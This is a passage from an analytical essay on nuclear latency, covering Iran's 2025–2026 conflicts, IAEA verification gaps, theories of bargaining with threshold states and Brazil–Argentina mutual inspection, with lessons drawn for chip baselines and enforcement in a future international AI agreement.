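The United States and Iran held indirect talks in Geneva on 17 and 26 February 2026, and Grossi attended to advise on verification. On 28 February the United States and Israel attacked again. *The U.S.-Iran MoU* (Lincy and Caves, 2026) lists their aims as ending the nuclear programme, destroying Iran's missile programme and navy, changing its leadership and making the region more stable. Iran fired missiles and drones at Israel and American bases and shut the Strait of Hormuz, a vital route for Gulf oil. The two sides reached a ceasefire on 8 April, according to Xinhua's *Tehran never leaves negotiating table, ready to engage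 in talks* (2026).

### The memorandum and its failure

Donald Trump and Pezeshkian signed a memorandum on 17 June 2026. In the text published by Axios (*Full text of U.S.-Iran memorandum of understanding*, 2026), Iran reaffirms that it will not acquire nuclear weapons. The two sides would decide later what to do with the enriched uranium, but at a minimum Iran would dilute it on site under IAEA supervision. Iran had offered to do this before the war, according to *MoU Released by the US Says Enriched Uranium Will Be Downblended*, an article on the campaigning site Antiwar.com.

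Diluting 440.9 kg of 60 percent uranium to 3.67 percent would take about 8.4 tonnes of natural uranium. By the enrichment formula, the enrichment work left for one bomb would rise from about 130 separative work units (SWU) to about 1,830. Dilution would therefore make a breakout take about 14 times as long with the same centrifuges, without removing any uranium from Iran.

The memorandum gave negotiators 60 days to agree on the details. In *The Latest Iran Deal Ignores the Lessons of the Past*, Acton (2026) warned with good reason that the memorandum's vague wording hid disagreements. Fighting flared up again (Arms Control Association, *Fighting Mars U.S.-Iranian Pledges to End War, Restart Nuclear Talks*), and the deadline passed on 17 August without a final agreement.

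On 9 September the IAEA's board reported Iran to the UN Security Council for the first time in 20 years, by 23 votes to 3, with 8 abstentions and Russia, China and Niger against. Russia and China can veto any action by the council, so The Jerusalem Post expected little concrete action to follow (*IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UNSC*).

### Threats to leave the treaty

Iranian lawmakers submitted a bill to leave the NPT that same month, according to Press TV's *Iranian lawmakers push for NPT withdrawal, submit bill to Parliament's Presiding Board* (2026). Mohsen Rezaei, the secretary of Iran's Supreme National Security Council, said that the government had not decided whether to leave. He said the government still followed a religious decree against nuclear weapons by the late supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, but that he did not know what would happen in future (Xinhua's *Iran's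 decision on NPT withdrawal depends on U.S. behavior* (2026)).

Calls for Iran to leave the NPT increased in November. Sputnik's *Iran Could Withdraw From NPT if Hostilities Resume* (2026) reported Rezaei's suggestion that Iran could leave if hostilities resumed. Press TV's *Iran's NPT exit debate* (2026) reported that the Assembly of Experts, the clerical body that chooses the supreme leader, also called for Iran to reconsider its membership. On 23 November the Russian parliament's newspaper, *Parlamentskaya Gazeta*, quoted the head of the Iranian parliament's national security committee as saying parliament could quickly pass an exit law once the leadership decided to leave.

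Diplomacy had nearly stopped by then. On 1 December Trump told reporters that the United States was no longer seeking an agreement (Xinhua's *Trump says U.S. no longer seeking agreement with Iran* (2026)). In an interview reported on 6 December, Araghchi said that Iran had never left the negotiating table, but Washington had to meet Iran's seven demands or first take steps to build confidence.

### What the inspectors no longer know

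Inspectors measure the contents of each uranium container once, then seal it and put a camera on the storeroom so that they don't have to weigh every container on every visit. On later visits they check that the seal is intact and the recording has no gaps. If so, the original measurement is still valid. The IAEA calls this continuity of knowledge. Once somebody breaks it, inspectors know only what was there on their last visit.

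That happened with Iran's enriched uranium in June 2025. Even the figure of 440.9 kg is partly an estimate, because inspectors had verified 432.9 kg and calculated the other 8 kg from how the plants had been running. As the attack began, Iran told the agency that it had "already adopted special measures" to protect its nuclear equipment and materials, but didn't say what they were, so it may have moved some of the uranium before the bombing began.

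Iran had stored uranium enriched to 20 and 60 percent in a tunnel complex at Esfahan, and the IAEA believes that more than 200 kg of the 60 percent material remains at one site. Commercial satellite images showed regular traffic at the tunnel entrance in February 2026, and the agency mentioned the traffic again in a report of 13 November. According to Arms Control Association's *Trump Casts Doubt on Iran Talks* (2026), the worry is presumably that Iran could be moving uranium to the uninspected enrichment plant. The agency doesn't know exactly where that plant is, whether the bombing damaged it or whether it contains uranium, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

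The uranium may also be at Fordow or at two sites near Natanz, a tunnel and Pickaxe Mountain, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Analysis of IAEA Iran Verification and Monitoring and NPT Safeguards Reports* (2026). The halls under Pickaxe Mountain may be 80 to 100 metres deep, and as of September 2025 the IAEA had never inspected them (Institute for the Study of War, *Iran Update September 26 2025*, 2025).

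None of this shows that Iran has diverted anything. In January 2026 the agency warned Iran that without reports and access it would be unable to rule out diversion. That is much weaker than an accusation, though politicians can easily conflate the two.

Letting the inspectors back in would not settle the matter at once. Rauf calculates that the 60 percent uranium could fit in as few as 16 cylinders, each about a metre long and 12 cm wide. Two of these would hold 55 kg, more than enough for a bomb. Suppose Iran presented 14 cylinders and said that the bombing had destroyed the other two. Inspectors would have to search contaminated rubble, possibly with unexploded bombs in it, for uranium that might have dispersed as dust. Their records of the tagged cylinders from just before the attack would help, but the inspectors might never be able to prove that nobody had driven the missing two away.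 Former officials in Furlong's *Veterans Of Iran Talks Say Verifying Uranium Stocks* expected the work to be a "heavy slog".

### Why current breakout estimates are unreliable

Nobody outside Iran now has reliable figures for the uranium or the centrifuges on which a breakout estimate depends. Inspectors have not seen the uranium since June 2025. The centrifuge count has been uncertain for longer, because Iran closed its centrifuge workshops to inspectors in February 2021, and no outside inventory includes any machines it made and hid after that.

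The next table applies the enrichment formula to different guesses, with the same waste level as before. It assumes each hidden centrifuge does 5 SWU a year, roughly what one of Iran's better models can do. The numbers of centrifuges are invented.

| Starting material | Stock in June 2025 (kg) | Work left for one bomb (SWU) | With 50 machines | With 200 machines | With 1,000 machines |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
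| 60 percent | 441 | 130 | 6 months | 7 weeks | 10 days |
| 20 percent | 184 | 500 | 2 years | 6 months | 5 weeks |
| 5 percent | 6,024 | 1,480 | 6 years | 18 months | 3.5 months |
| Natural uranium | Not counted | 5,020 | 20 years | 5 years | 1 year |

The estimates range from ten days to twenty years, and the public evidence can't rule out either extreme. The table also leaves out the time needed to dig out the uranium, set up the machines and build a weapon. But its estimates may be too long in one respect, because Davenport notes that 60 percent uranium can technically be used in a bomb without further enrichment, though the bomb would be large and unwieldy.

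Anyone who gives a single figure for Iran's current breakout time is therefore choosing one row and one column of the table. Before June 2025, independent analysts and the US government broadly agreed on the figure because they all used the inspectors' numbers.

### Did force lengthen the time to a bomb?

In the summer of 2025 the United States and Israel claimed to have set Iran's nuclear programme back by up to two years. Chatham House's *The IAEA and Iran reached an agreement on inspections* (2025) describes this claim as difficult to verify. Other intelligence assessments were less optimistic.

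The damage to the declared plants was severe. The Institute for Science and International Security estimated that the June strikes had knocked out nearly 22,000 centrifuges and left "no identifiable route" to weapons-grade uranium at those plants, according to Iran International's *June strikes destroyed 22,000 Iranian centrifuges, think tank says* (2025). The strikes also hit plants Iran would need to turn uranium gas into metal, and in both wars the attackers bombed sites linked to weapon design. Iranian officials said in late 2025 that Iran was no longer enriching uranium.

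The IAEA's assessment had hardly changed after the second war, according to The Algemeiner's *First IAEA Report on Iran’s Nuclear Program Since February Shows Little Change* (2026). This is weak evidence that the war achieved nothing, since inspectors had seen none of the damaged plants in the meantime. But it does show that nobody had accounted for the uranium that supposedly made force necessary, either eight months after the first strikes or after 38 days of war.

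I think force very probably lengthened an open breakout, because Iran can no longer use thousands of centrifuges at Natanz and Fordow to finish the job in a week. I think it also made a sneakout much harder to detect. Before the strikes, inspectors were supposed to check such highly enriched material every month, according to PBS's *UN nuclear watchdog says it's unable to verify*. Monthly checks couldn't guarantee warning of a week-long dash, but inspectors would have found out soon afterwards. Now Iran could take a year over the same work, and other governments would depend on their spies to notice.

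Whether the trade was worthwhile depends on how good those spies are. Israel in particular seems to have penetrated Iran deeply, and a government confident of finding a hidden plant might sensibly accept less inspection in exchange for a slower programme. Other countries have to trust that such a plant would be found. On 19 November 2026 the United States, Britain, France and Germany were still demanding that Iran let the inspectors back (Israel National News' *Iran's enriched uranium raises alarm as Western powers demand inspections* (2026)), which suggests that they do not consider intelligence an adequate substitute for inspections.

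### Why latency did not protect Iran

Iran's nuclear latency clearly failed to deter two attacks, but the reason is harder to establish because the attackers and their critics disagree about what Iran was doing.

Benjamin Netanyahu, Israel's prime minister, said in June 2025 that Iran had recently taken steps to turn its enriched uranium into weapons and could have one within months. Tulsi Gabbard, then director of national intelligence, had told Congress in March that American intelligence judged that Iran was not building a weapon and that Khamenei had not authorised one. Trump said she was wrong.

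A country's threat to build a bomb if attacked no longer deters an attacker who thinks it will probably build one anyway. Iran's conduct made that easier to believe. After the IAEA's board censured it in November 2024, Iran announced that it would quadruple its monthly production of uranium enriched to 60 percent. Iran presumably meant this as pressure, but to outsiders it looked much like a race to build a bomb.

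The 2026 attack fits this explanation less well, because Iran's main enrichment plants were already wrecked and its diplomats had been negotiating two days earlier. Iran had also not openly rushed to build a bomb after the first strikes, which may have made its threat to do so less believable to the attackers. After an attack, a state that relies on such a threat risks provoking another if it carries the threat out, but weakens the threat if it holds back.

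Iran's control of the Strait of Hormuz seems to have given it more leverage than its uranium. *Assessing the US-Iran MOU and Prospects for Negotiations* (Lowenstein, 2026) attributes the memorandum's terms to economic and political pressure on Trump. JD Vance, the American vice-president, blamed the war for the Republicans' losses in the November midterms.

### Too far, not far enough, or neither

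Iranians who want to change the country's nuclear policy come closest to arguing that Iran stopped too early. Euronews' *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT* (2026) describes an intense debate in Iran's ruling circles, and Stephen N R, in *Has Iran moved closer to a nuclear bomb*, reports that Iran has raised the prospect of enriching to 90 percent. The argument is appealing because North Korea left the NPT, tested a bomb and has not been attacked. But North Korea could devastate Seoul with artillery even before it had a bomb. Iran would have had to take the last steps while inspectors and Israeli intelligence were watching, and might only have brought the attack forward.

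Trump and the Israeli government think Iran went too far. Iran's civilian programme had little need for so much uranium enriched to 60 percent. After the midterms Trump said he was "totally convinced" that the strikes had been necessary and that he would order them again. *Reversal of Fortunes* (Makovsky, Hannah and colleagues, 2026), from the hawkish American think tank JINSA, argues that the United States then wasted its military success. It calls the memorandum highly flawed and far short of Trump's original aims.

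Iran's government says the nuclear programme was a pretext. Its mission to the IAEA accused Washington of trying to force Iran's surrender and plunder its oil. Lowenstein of J Street, an American pro-Israel group that favours diplomacy, calls the 2026 conflict a "war of choice". Perry World House's *An Analysis of the U.S.-Iran Memorandum of Understanding* traces the trouble to 2018, when Trump left a deal whose limits Iran was observing.

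The charge that Iran went too far is fairly persuasive for June 2025, when its uranium stock was large and growing. The war aims of February 2026 included sinking Iran's navy and replacing its leaders, which supports those who see other motives. Diluting Iran's 441 kg of uranium would not have satisfied a government with those aims.

### Iran's legal case

Iran's strongest legal argument is that the attacks themselves were unlawful. Resolutions of the IAEA's General Conference treat an armed attack on peaceful nuclear facilities as a violation of the UN Charter, international law and the agency's statute. Grossi reminded the board of this on the day Israel attacked. A finding of non-compliance gives no country the right to bomb another. Israel and the United States claimed self-defence, but Iran had no bomb, and the public evidence does not show that it was about to use one.

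Iran has a weaker case when it says the attacks excuse it from inspections. It argues that its safeguards agreement has no provisions for wartime, and in February 2026 it called normal safeguards "legally untenable and materially impracticable". The IAEA replies that Iran cannot suspend the agreement under any circumstances and must report without delay on any material it may have lost.

Iran's practical argument for withholding information is better than its legal one. If Iran told inspectors where its uranium was, the information might reach the people choosing targets, and nobody has credibly promised not to attack Iran again. But Iran could have cooperated more without opening its tunnels. The agency had offered to examine the design of the Esfahan plant at an office in Tehran instead of at the site, and in November it was still waiting for the information.

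Iran says sanctions lapsed for good on 18 October 2025, when the Security Council resolution behind the 2015 deal expired. But the IAEA treats the Council's earlier resolutions as back in force, so it expects Iran to suspend all enrichment.

The bombing of declared plants surely gives Iran grounds to use the NPT's withdrawal clause. Leaving would end the safeguards agreement after three months and remove the legal basis for asking where the uranium is. But it would also convince many governments that Israel had been right. Iran's leaders may therefore gain more from threatening to leave than from leaving.

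### Force against an AI programme

MIRI's draft AI agreement relies partly on a credible threat to disable data centres. Iran's case suggests that carrying out such a threat could end inspections at every surviving site. If an attack destroyed 90,000 of a country's 100,000 H100 chips and the country then expelled the inspectors, it could keep training on the other 10,000 without monitoring. The delay gained by the attack would shrink as training methods improved.

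The comparison with AI is imperfect because ten thousand chips need so much power that they are harder to hide in a tunnel than 16 cylinders of uranium. A trained model is easier to hide, and copies may survive an attack on a data centre. If the country let inspectors stay, cutting a site's power would slow a violation while they kept track of the chips.

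## Building capacity first to bargain with it later

Governments also use nuclear latency to win concessions from other governments, by threatening to go further and offering to stop. American intelligence noticed this tactic in 1975, after Australia, Italy, South Korea and West Germany had used it to seek military help or firmer defence commitments from Washington. The CIA expected more states to "exploit their threshold positions, as much or more than their actual capabilities". *Threatening Proliferation* (Volpe, 2018) names Pakistan, North Korea, Egypt, Libya, Iran and Saudi Arabia as states that later tried it.

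If this works, a government that expects to negotiate limits has a reason to build first.

### Why more capacity can mean less leverage

Tristan Volpe, an American political scientist, argues that a government that builds nuclear capacity as a bargaining tool must convince its rival of two things. The rival must believe that the government could build a bomb, or it will ignore the threat. It must also believe that the government will stop in return for concessions, or it will have no reason to make them. As the government gets closer to a bomb, its threat becomes more believable, but its promise to stop becomes less so.

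Some invented numbers illustrate the effect. Suppose a rival thinks a country with only blueprints has a 10 percent chance of managing to build a bomb and a 90 percent chance of keeping a promise not to. Multiplying the two gives 9 percent. For a country with its first working enrichment plant, the chances might be 60 and 70 percent, which gives 42 percent. For a country weeks from a bomb, they might be 95 and 20 percent, which gives 19 percent.

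Volpe's 2023 book *Leveraging Latency*, as summarised by New Books Network, places the best bargaining position around the point where a state becomes able to produce fissile material. *Proliferation Persuasion* (Volpe 2015), an earlier version of the argument, gives two reasons why it is harder to promise restraint after that. The rival demands deeper cuts and more intrusive inspections. The programme also acquires scientists, officials and officers whose careers depend on it, so a leader who wants a deal may be unable to deliver one.

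A state can strengthen its promise not to build nuclear weapons by leaving its plants above ground, where others could bomb them, or by depending on foreign fuel that suppliers could cut off. It can also bring in a third country to punish it if it cheats. Volpe sorts past attempts at this kind of bargaining by the severity of the threat and the strength of the promise.

| | Strong promise to stop | Weak promise to stop |
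|---|---|---|
| Moderate threat | Concessions: Italy in the 1960s, West Germany 1969, Japan 1972, North Korea 1994, Libya 2003 | Stalemate: Japan 1964, North Korea 1993, Iran 2005 |
| Severe threat | A deal at a high price: Iran 2013 | Punishment: North Korea 2006, Iran 2009 |

The threat becomes severe once the state has enough material for a bomb or could make it quickly. The table omits states without an enrichment or reprocessing plant because Volpe thinks they threaten too early. South Korea had only contracts for its plants in 1975, and Washington responded by putting the whole alliance in doubt.

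### Okinawa and Yongbyon

The United States had governed Okinawa since 1945 and kept large bases and nuclear weapons there. Japan's prime minister, Eisaku Sato, wanted the islands back. Japanese scientists had separated plutonium in experiments, and Japan was preparing its reprocessing plant at Tokai. Volpe argues that Sato privately linked Japan's nuclear future to Okinawa's. In November 1969 Richard Nixon agreed to return the islands in 1972, and Japan signed the NPT three months later.

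The United States and Japan were allies and trusted each other enough for Washington to make one large concession early. Japan could even expand its plutonium industry afterward, because it had already made its promise.

But Washington had other reasons to give Okinawa back. Protests there threatened the bases, and from 1970 either country could give notice to end their security treaty. Volpe's definition also requires an explicit link between the demand and the nuclear programme, yet he describes Sato's linkages as subtle. The case is better evidence that Japanese leaders expected latency to help than that latency won them the islands.

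North Korea was much blunter. In March 1993 it announced that it would leave the NPT, then suspended the withdrawal a day before it was due to take effect, after the United States agreed to talks. In May 1994 it began unloading its reactor at Yongbyon, whose fuel held enough plutonium for perhaps five bombs. The Clinton administration considered bombing the site. Former president Jimmy Carter flew to Pyongyang in June, and in October the United States and North Korea signed the Agreed Framework.

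North Korea froze the reactor and the reprocessing plant and stopped building two larger reactors. In return it was to get two power reactors less suited to making bombs, plus 500,000 tonnes of heavy fuel oil a year until the first one was running. The plutonium freeze lasted eight years and collapsed after the United States accused North Korea of secretly working on enrichment and after the oil deliveries stopped.

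In 2007, after its first nuclear test, North Korea received another offer of staged rewards, this time for disabling Yongbyon. It took some of the first steps and then lost interest. A former American official told Volpe that the gain was not worth the effort.

The contrast between 1994 and 2007 fits the theory well, but it is doubtful that the threat behind the 1994 deal was moderate. In late 1993, American intelligence agencies thought it more likely than not that North Korea had already separated enough plutonium for one or two bombs. Volpe's own dividing line would make that threat severe and move the 1994 deal to the lower row of the table. There is a risk of calling a threat moderate because the talks succeeded.

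### Sweden and Italy

Sweden and Italy seem to have gained something with less capacity than Volpe considers necessary. According to Levite and Dalton, Sweden explored nuclear weapons in the 1950s and obtained from the United States both help with civil nuclear energy and a tacit commitment of nuclear protection. Sweden was formally neutral, so it could hardly have asked for that protection openly.

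Italy drew Washington's attention to its project with France and West Germany to develop nuclear weapons. It then dropped out of the project and took part in NATO's nuclear-sharing arrangements, under which the United States stations nuclear weapons with allies. Levite and Dalton suggest that leaders who dislike nuclear weapons may move towards them so that others will offer them something in return for stopping.

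Italy had no working reprocessing plant until about 1966, well after that project ended. A rich industrial country with capable partners may not need one to be taken seriously. The United States also wanted to keep Italy in NATO and Sweden out of Soviet hands, so both might have received much of this anyway.

### Iran's offers and its centrifuges, 2003 to 2013

Iran entered talks in 2003 because outsiders had exposed its plant at Natanz the year before. A former spokesman for its negotiators described the strategy as turning threats into opportunities by seeking the largest concessions in return for cooperation. Britain, France and Germany led the talks at first, and China, Russia and the United States joined them in making the main offer in 2006.

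The centrifuge counts below follow the IAEA's reports from the time.

| Round | Iran's centrifuges | Iran's position | The other side's offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2003 | About 160, in testing | Suspend enrichment, sign the Additional Protocol | Easier access to technology once doubts were settled |
| March to August 2005 | 164, idle | Start with 3,000 machines, under extra inspection | Fuel, reactors and trade if Iran gave up enrichment |
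| June 2006 | 164 running | Talks, but no suspension beforehand | A similar package, with enrichment suspended first |
| Summer 2008 | About 3,300 running | Broad talks, still no suspension | Six weeks without new sanctions if Iran added no machines |
| October 2009 | About 4,000 running, 8,700 installed | Agreed to send out 1,200 kg of low-enriched uranium gas, then backed away | Fuel for a research reactor in Tehran |
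| Spring 2012 | About 9,500 running | Discuss 20 percent enrichment in return for sanctions relief and a recognised right to enrich | Reactor fuel and aircraft parts for ending it and closing Fordow |
| November 2013 | About 9,900 running, 19,000 installed | Freeze the programme, stop at 5 percent, dilute or convert the 20 percent stock | About $7 billion in relief, and some enrichment in a final deal |

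In the summer of 2005, when Iran had one idle group of centrifuges, the Europeans made it an offer that allowed no enrichment. Eight years later, Iran had nearly 19,000 centrifuges, and six powers accepted that it would keep some enrichment. *Let's Make a Deal* quotes John Bolton, a former American ambassador to the United Nations, who called this a surrender that abandoned "a decade of Western insistence" on ending enrichment.

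Hassan Rouhani, Iran's chief negotiator in the early rounds, had predicted something similar in a speech to Iranian officials published in 2005. He said that Iran had kept installing equipment at Esfahan while it talked to the Europeans. If Iran could complete the whole fuel cycle, he expected other countries to see they had no choice but to accept it. Rouhani was president when the 2013 deal was signed.

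### What the machines bought

The extra centrifuges very probably helped Iran gain acceptance of enrichment. Barack Obama said in December 2013 that he would remove every nut and bolt of Iran's programme if he could, but did not think it possible. Most of the limits Iran accepted in 2013 resembled ones it had offered by 2005, so the other side had changed its position more than Iran had.

But the American government had also changed. George W. Bush's administration opposed any enrichment in Iran, and Jack Straw, Britain's foreign secretary in 2005, later said that the dispute could have been settled that year if not for Washington. If Straw was right, a different president might have accepted a small plant before Iran had built a large one.

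The timing suggests that the first few thousand machines mattered more than the rest. The fuel swap proposed in October 2009 would have let Iran keep its centrifuges running, even though Security Council resolutions already prohibited this. Iran then more than doubled the number of running machines and began enriching to 20 percent. These steps gave it something to give up in the 2013 negotiations, but they also brought sanctions that cut its oil exports by more than half between 2011 and 2013. Much of what Iran then received was relief from penalties it would not otherwise have faced.

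Iran's gain in permitted capacity was also modest. It had asked for 3,000 centrifuges in 2005, and the 2015 deal allowed it 5,060. Asking for more did not help much. In July 2014 the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, said Iran needed 190,000 separative work units (SWU) a year, which Brookings' *The Grand Bargain* equates to roughly 190,000 of Iran's basic centrifuges. The deal allowed under 3 percent of that number, and *The Grand Bargain* argues that Iran made the sweeping concessions on enrichment.

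Volpe blames the 2005 failure on a weak Iranian promise, and Iran had certainly given others reason to doubt its word. But the Europeans were also refusing to let Iran enrich uranium, which was what it wanted most. A state can be at the best point for bargaining and still get nothing if its rival thinks it can hold out for zero enrichment.

### When it pays to buy a state off

William Spaniel, who helped create the ν-CLEAR scores, has a different explanation of why these deals hold. In the acknowledgments to *Bargaining over the Bomb* (Spaniel 2019), he recalls watching Obama urge Iran in 2009 to trade its programme for concessions. He set out to prove that such a deal could not work, but found from his model that it could.

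Suppose a state and its rival divide something worth 100 a year. Without a bomb the state gets 30, and with one it would get 50 from the following year. Building costs K, once. Both sides value next year at δ times this year, with δ = 0.9. In this simplified version of the model, the smallest yearly payment x that stops the state from building is:

x = 50 − K(1 − δ)/δ

If K is 90, the payment is 40. Taking 40 every year is worth 40/(1 − 0.9), or 400. Taking 40 this year and building is worth 40 − 90 + 450, which is also 400, so the state has no reason to build. The rival keeps 60 a year, worth 600. If it had offered only 30, the state would have built, and the rival would have had 70 for one year and 50 every year after, worth 520. Both sides gain by avoiding the 90 that a bomb would cost.

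| Cost of building | Payment needed each year | What the rival does |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 49 | Refuses, keeps 70 for a year, then lives with the bomb |
| 90 | 40 | Pays 40 every year |
| 200 | None above the usual 30 | Pays nothing extra, and the state doesn't build |

A bomb that is too cheap to build weakens a state's bargaining position. *Explaining Butter for Bombs Agreements* (Duck of Minerva, 2012) argues that the cost must be small enough for the state to bear but large enough to make building the bomb unattractive. A state that has nearly finished a bomb has little left to spend, so this conclusion is close to Volpe's, though the reasoning differs.

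The rival can also threaten war. Suppose a preventive war would leave the rival with 45 a year after its losses, worth 450. The rival would rather accept a bomb that takes 20 a year from it than fight. But if the bomb would raise the state's share to 80, accepting it would be worth only 250, so the rival would attack. The state foresees this, so it doesn't build the bomb and gets no payment. This assumes the rival can detect the work and destroy it, which was not a safe assumption in Iran's case.

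The rival has to keep paying for as long as the state could still build nuclear weapons. Spaniel (2019), in *The Theory of Butter-for-Bombs Agreements*, explains that the deal works because the state would start building if the payments stopped. The rival would have no reason to pay a state that could no longer build weapons, so a state that expects to lose its capacity may build them while it can. *Bargaining Over the Bomb* (2016), Stanford FSI's abstract of a talk by Spaniel, gives this as one of the two main causes of failure.

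This makes it awkward to ask a state to dismantle its plants. If dismantling raised K from 90 to 180, the payment in the example would fall from 40 to 30. The state would lose 10 a year forever, worth 100 today, and would reasonably want that 100 in advance. Libya began giving up its centrifuges in 2003 in return for better relations and an end to sanctions. In 2011 NATO aircraft helped rebels overthrow its leader, Muammar Gaddafi.

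Spaniel (2019), in *Do Nuclear Agreements Work?*, says that more than five times as many states could have developed nuclear weapons as did, and attributes the difference to agreements. That seems to give agreements too much credit. Fuhrmann and Tkach's count of enrichment and reprocessing plants gives a ratio of only about three. Some of the states that could have built weapons but didn't had no enemy that justified the expense, or had voters who would not have accepted it.

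### Whether others copied

The obvious objection to rewarding a threshold state is that other governments will notice. Levite and Dalton worry that any such reward would entice them to follow its example.

Research has found that few states have chosen to stop at the threshold since the 1980s, which fits the steady number of countries with enrichment or reprocessing plants. Plants are expensive, the reward is uncertain, and export controls have made the plants harder to copy. According to Volpe, Japan took eight years to bring its first centrifuge plant into operation with foreign help, while Iran struggled for seventeen.

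But governments do copy each other's demands. In the same speech, Rouhani pointed to Brazil's fuel cycle and Pakistan's bomb as things the world had opposed and then accepted. In 2009, the United Arab Emirates promised the United States not to enrich uranium. Ed Royce, an American congressman, said the UAE's ambassador told him after the Iran deal that the country no longer felt bound by that promise. The UAE has not built an enrichment plant since.

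Governments learn from the failures too. North Korea's foreign ministry said in 2011 that the bombing of Libya showed what happens to countries that disarm. What a government learns from these cases probably depends on whether it already wanted a bomb.

### Building before an AI agreement

An AI agreement could create the same incentive through its baseline, the figure used to calculate each country's limit. Suppose the agreement let each country keep the chips it owned on the day it signed. If two countries had 100,000 and 50,000 H100s when talks began, the second could buy another 50,000 before signing. That would halve its AI breakout time, and it would keep that advantage for as long as the agreement lasted.

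Making everyone give up half their chips would weaken this incentive but not remove it, because the country could still keep 25,000 of the extra 50,000. MIRI's draft creates a similar incentive by letting parties keep their chips and existing models.

A build-up before signing isn't always harmful. Fearon (2011) models two equal states that accumulate weapons over several periods. They either arm until a sudden breakout would give too little advantage to justify an attack, or fight at the start because arming to that level would cost too much. A country with few chips might similarly feel safer signing once it had enough to respond if the leader cheated. But if two countries both doubled their holdings, they would keep the same ratio and halve the breakout time.

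Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, proposed a strategy related to building capacity first and bargaining with it later in the essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). A coalition of democracies would gain a lead in AI, partly by denying chips to its adversaries, and then offer other countries a share of the benefits in return for their support. Amodei did not propose using that lead to set treaty limits.

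Official American statements prioritize leading in AI and say little about bargaining. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 aimed for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". In November 2026 Donald Trump said he did not mind guardrails on AI, provided they did not leave the United States far behind China, according to Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed* (2026). A president who holds that condition would have good reason to build before agreeing to any limit.

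China's chip programme is also poor evidence that states build capacity to raise their baseline in a later agreement. China was subsidising its chip industry years before anyone seriously proposed limits on AI training, and American export controls gave it a stronger reason to continue. In April 2025 Xi Jinping called for self-reliance in AI, including advanced chips. The programme still has far to go, and Epoch AI's *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (2026) estimates that one of China's largest AI data centres has about 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest. Whatever the programme's purpose, its chips would raise China's baseline if an agreement counted existing holdings.

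A government can also improve its relative position by reducing its rival's capacity. Chinese companies had been using Nvidia chips in data centres abroad, so they did not have to import them. Since 19 November 2026, an American rule has required licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). According to unnamed sources cited in The Business Times article *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), Moonshot, a Chinese AI company, expected the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it lost this access completely.

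The rule took effect on the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. Nothing public links it to a future treaty, and Washington has restricted chips for years for military and commercial reasons. But if an agreement counted the computing power a country uses, wherever the chips are, the rule would reduce China's baseline. It could also give Chinese companies a motive to run their largest projects before their access ends, like the one Spaniel describes in states about to lose their capacity.

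The public evidence shows governments seeking a lead in AI, but none of it shows them buying chips to secure a higher limit in a future treaty. The two motives would be hard to tell apart, because a large new data centre can also earn money. By contrast, Iran's 60 percent enriched uranium had no plausible commercial use, so other governments could recognise it as pressure.

### Choosing the date

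Nuclear negotiators have dealt with baselines in several ways, one of which is to set a cutoff date in the past. The NPT opened for signature in July 1968 but recognises as nuclear-weapon states only those that had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967, so no state could gain that status by rushing to test during the final negotiations. India, which had not tested by the cutoff, refused to join as a result.

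The first American–Soviet agreement to limit offensive missiles, in 1972, froze land-based launchers at the number each side had or was already building. The two countries had roughly equal numbers when the talks began in 1969. By 1972 the Soviet Union had about 1,600, including those under construction, and the United States had 1,054. The Soviet Union might well have built the extra launchers anyway, and the Americans accepted the gap partly because they led in warheads. Still, the agreement let the Soviet Union keep the lead in launchers it had gained by building during the talks.

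The 2013 interim deal with Iran froze what the country had while talks continued. The 2015 deal instead set limits by working back from a breakout time. Iran's extra centrifuges may have helped it win the argument over whether it could enrich, but they did not determine how many it could run.

Basing AI limits on the chips each country held at a past date would remove the reward for buying more during talks, if governments announced the date early and meant it. They would need good records of who held what on that date, and Epoch AI still cannot trace millions of chips to an owner. A past date would also preserve the American lead, and China could object to it for much the same reason India objected to the NPT. Setting limits by working back from a breakout time would avoid rewarding countries for starting early or rushing to buy chips late, but the country with the most chips would have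 to give up the most.

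## Brazil and Argentina: rivals who inspect each other

Brazil and Argentina have sent engineers to inspect each other's nuclear plants since 1992, although their programmes have never been equal. Their treaty does not limit how much uranium either country may enrich, so they never had to choose a baseline.

### Two programmes around 1980

In 1980 Brazil had about four times Argentina's population and a much larger economy, but Argentina was ahead in nuclear technology. It had opened Latin America's first nuclear power station, Atucha, in 1974. The reactor ran on natural uranium, so Argentina did not need foreign enrichment to fuel it. Argentine engineers were also building a small reprocessing plant at Ezeiza, near Buenos Aires, and in 1978 they had secretly started work on an enrichment plant at Pilcaniyeu in Patagonia.

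In 1975 Brazil ordered up to eight reactors from West Germany, along with enrichment and reprocessing technology. The German enrichment method worked poorly and the imported plants were subject to IAEA inspection, so from 1979 Brazil's armed forces ran a second programme in secret and without safeguards. As part of it, the navy developed centrifuges to make submarine fuel.

Some Brazilian officers wanted the country to have a nuclear weapons programme eventually. *The Origins of Nuclear Cooperation between Brazil and Argentina* (Spektor, 2015) finds that they never won significant political support, and that the navy, which argued against a bomb, won the struggle for money and authority. Argentina's government could not be sure of this at the time. Generals governed both countries, and neither belonged to the NPT, which both considered discriminatory.

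### From a dam to a treaty

Brazil and Argentina's worst quarrel in the 1970s was over the Itaipu dam, which Brazil and Paraguay were building upstream of Argentina on the Paraná river. The three countries did not settle the dispute until October 1979. In May 1980 the military presidents of Argentina and Brazil, Jorge Videla and João Figueiredo, signed a nuclear cooperation agreement that did not provide for inspections. Argentina later lent Brazil uranium concentrate, and a Brazilian company made part of a pressure vessel for an Argentine reactor.

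In November 1983, before Argentina announced that it could enrich uranium, its president wrote to Brazil's President Figueiredo so that Brazil could respond calmly and not appear to have been caught off guard. Brazil did the same in September 1987, when President José Sarney told his Argentine counterpart, Raúl Alfonsín, about the Brazilian navy's enrichment work before announcing it.

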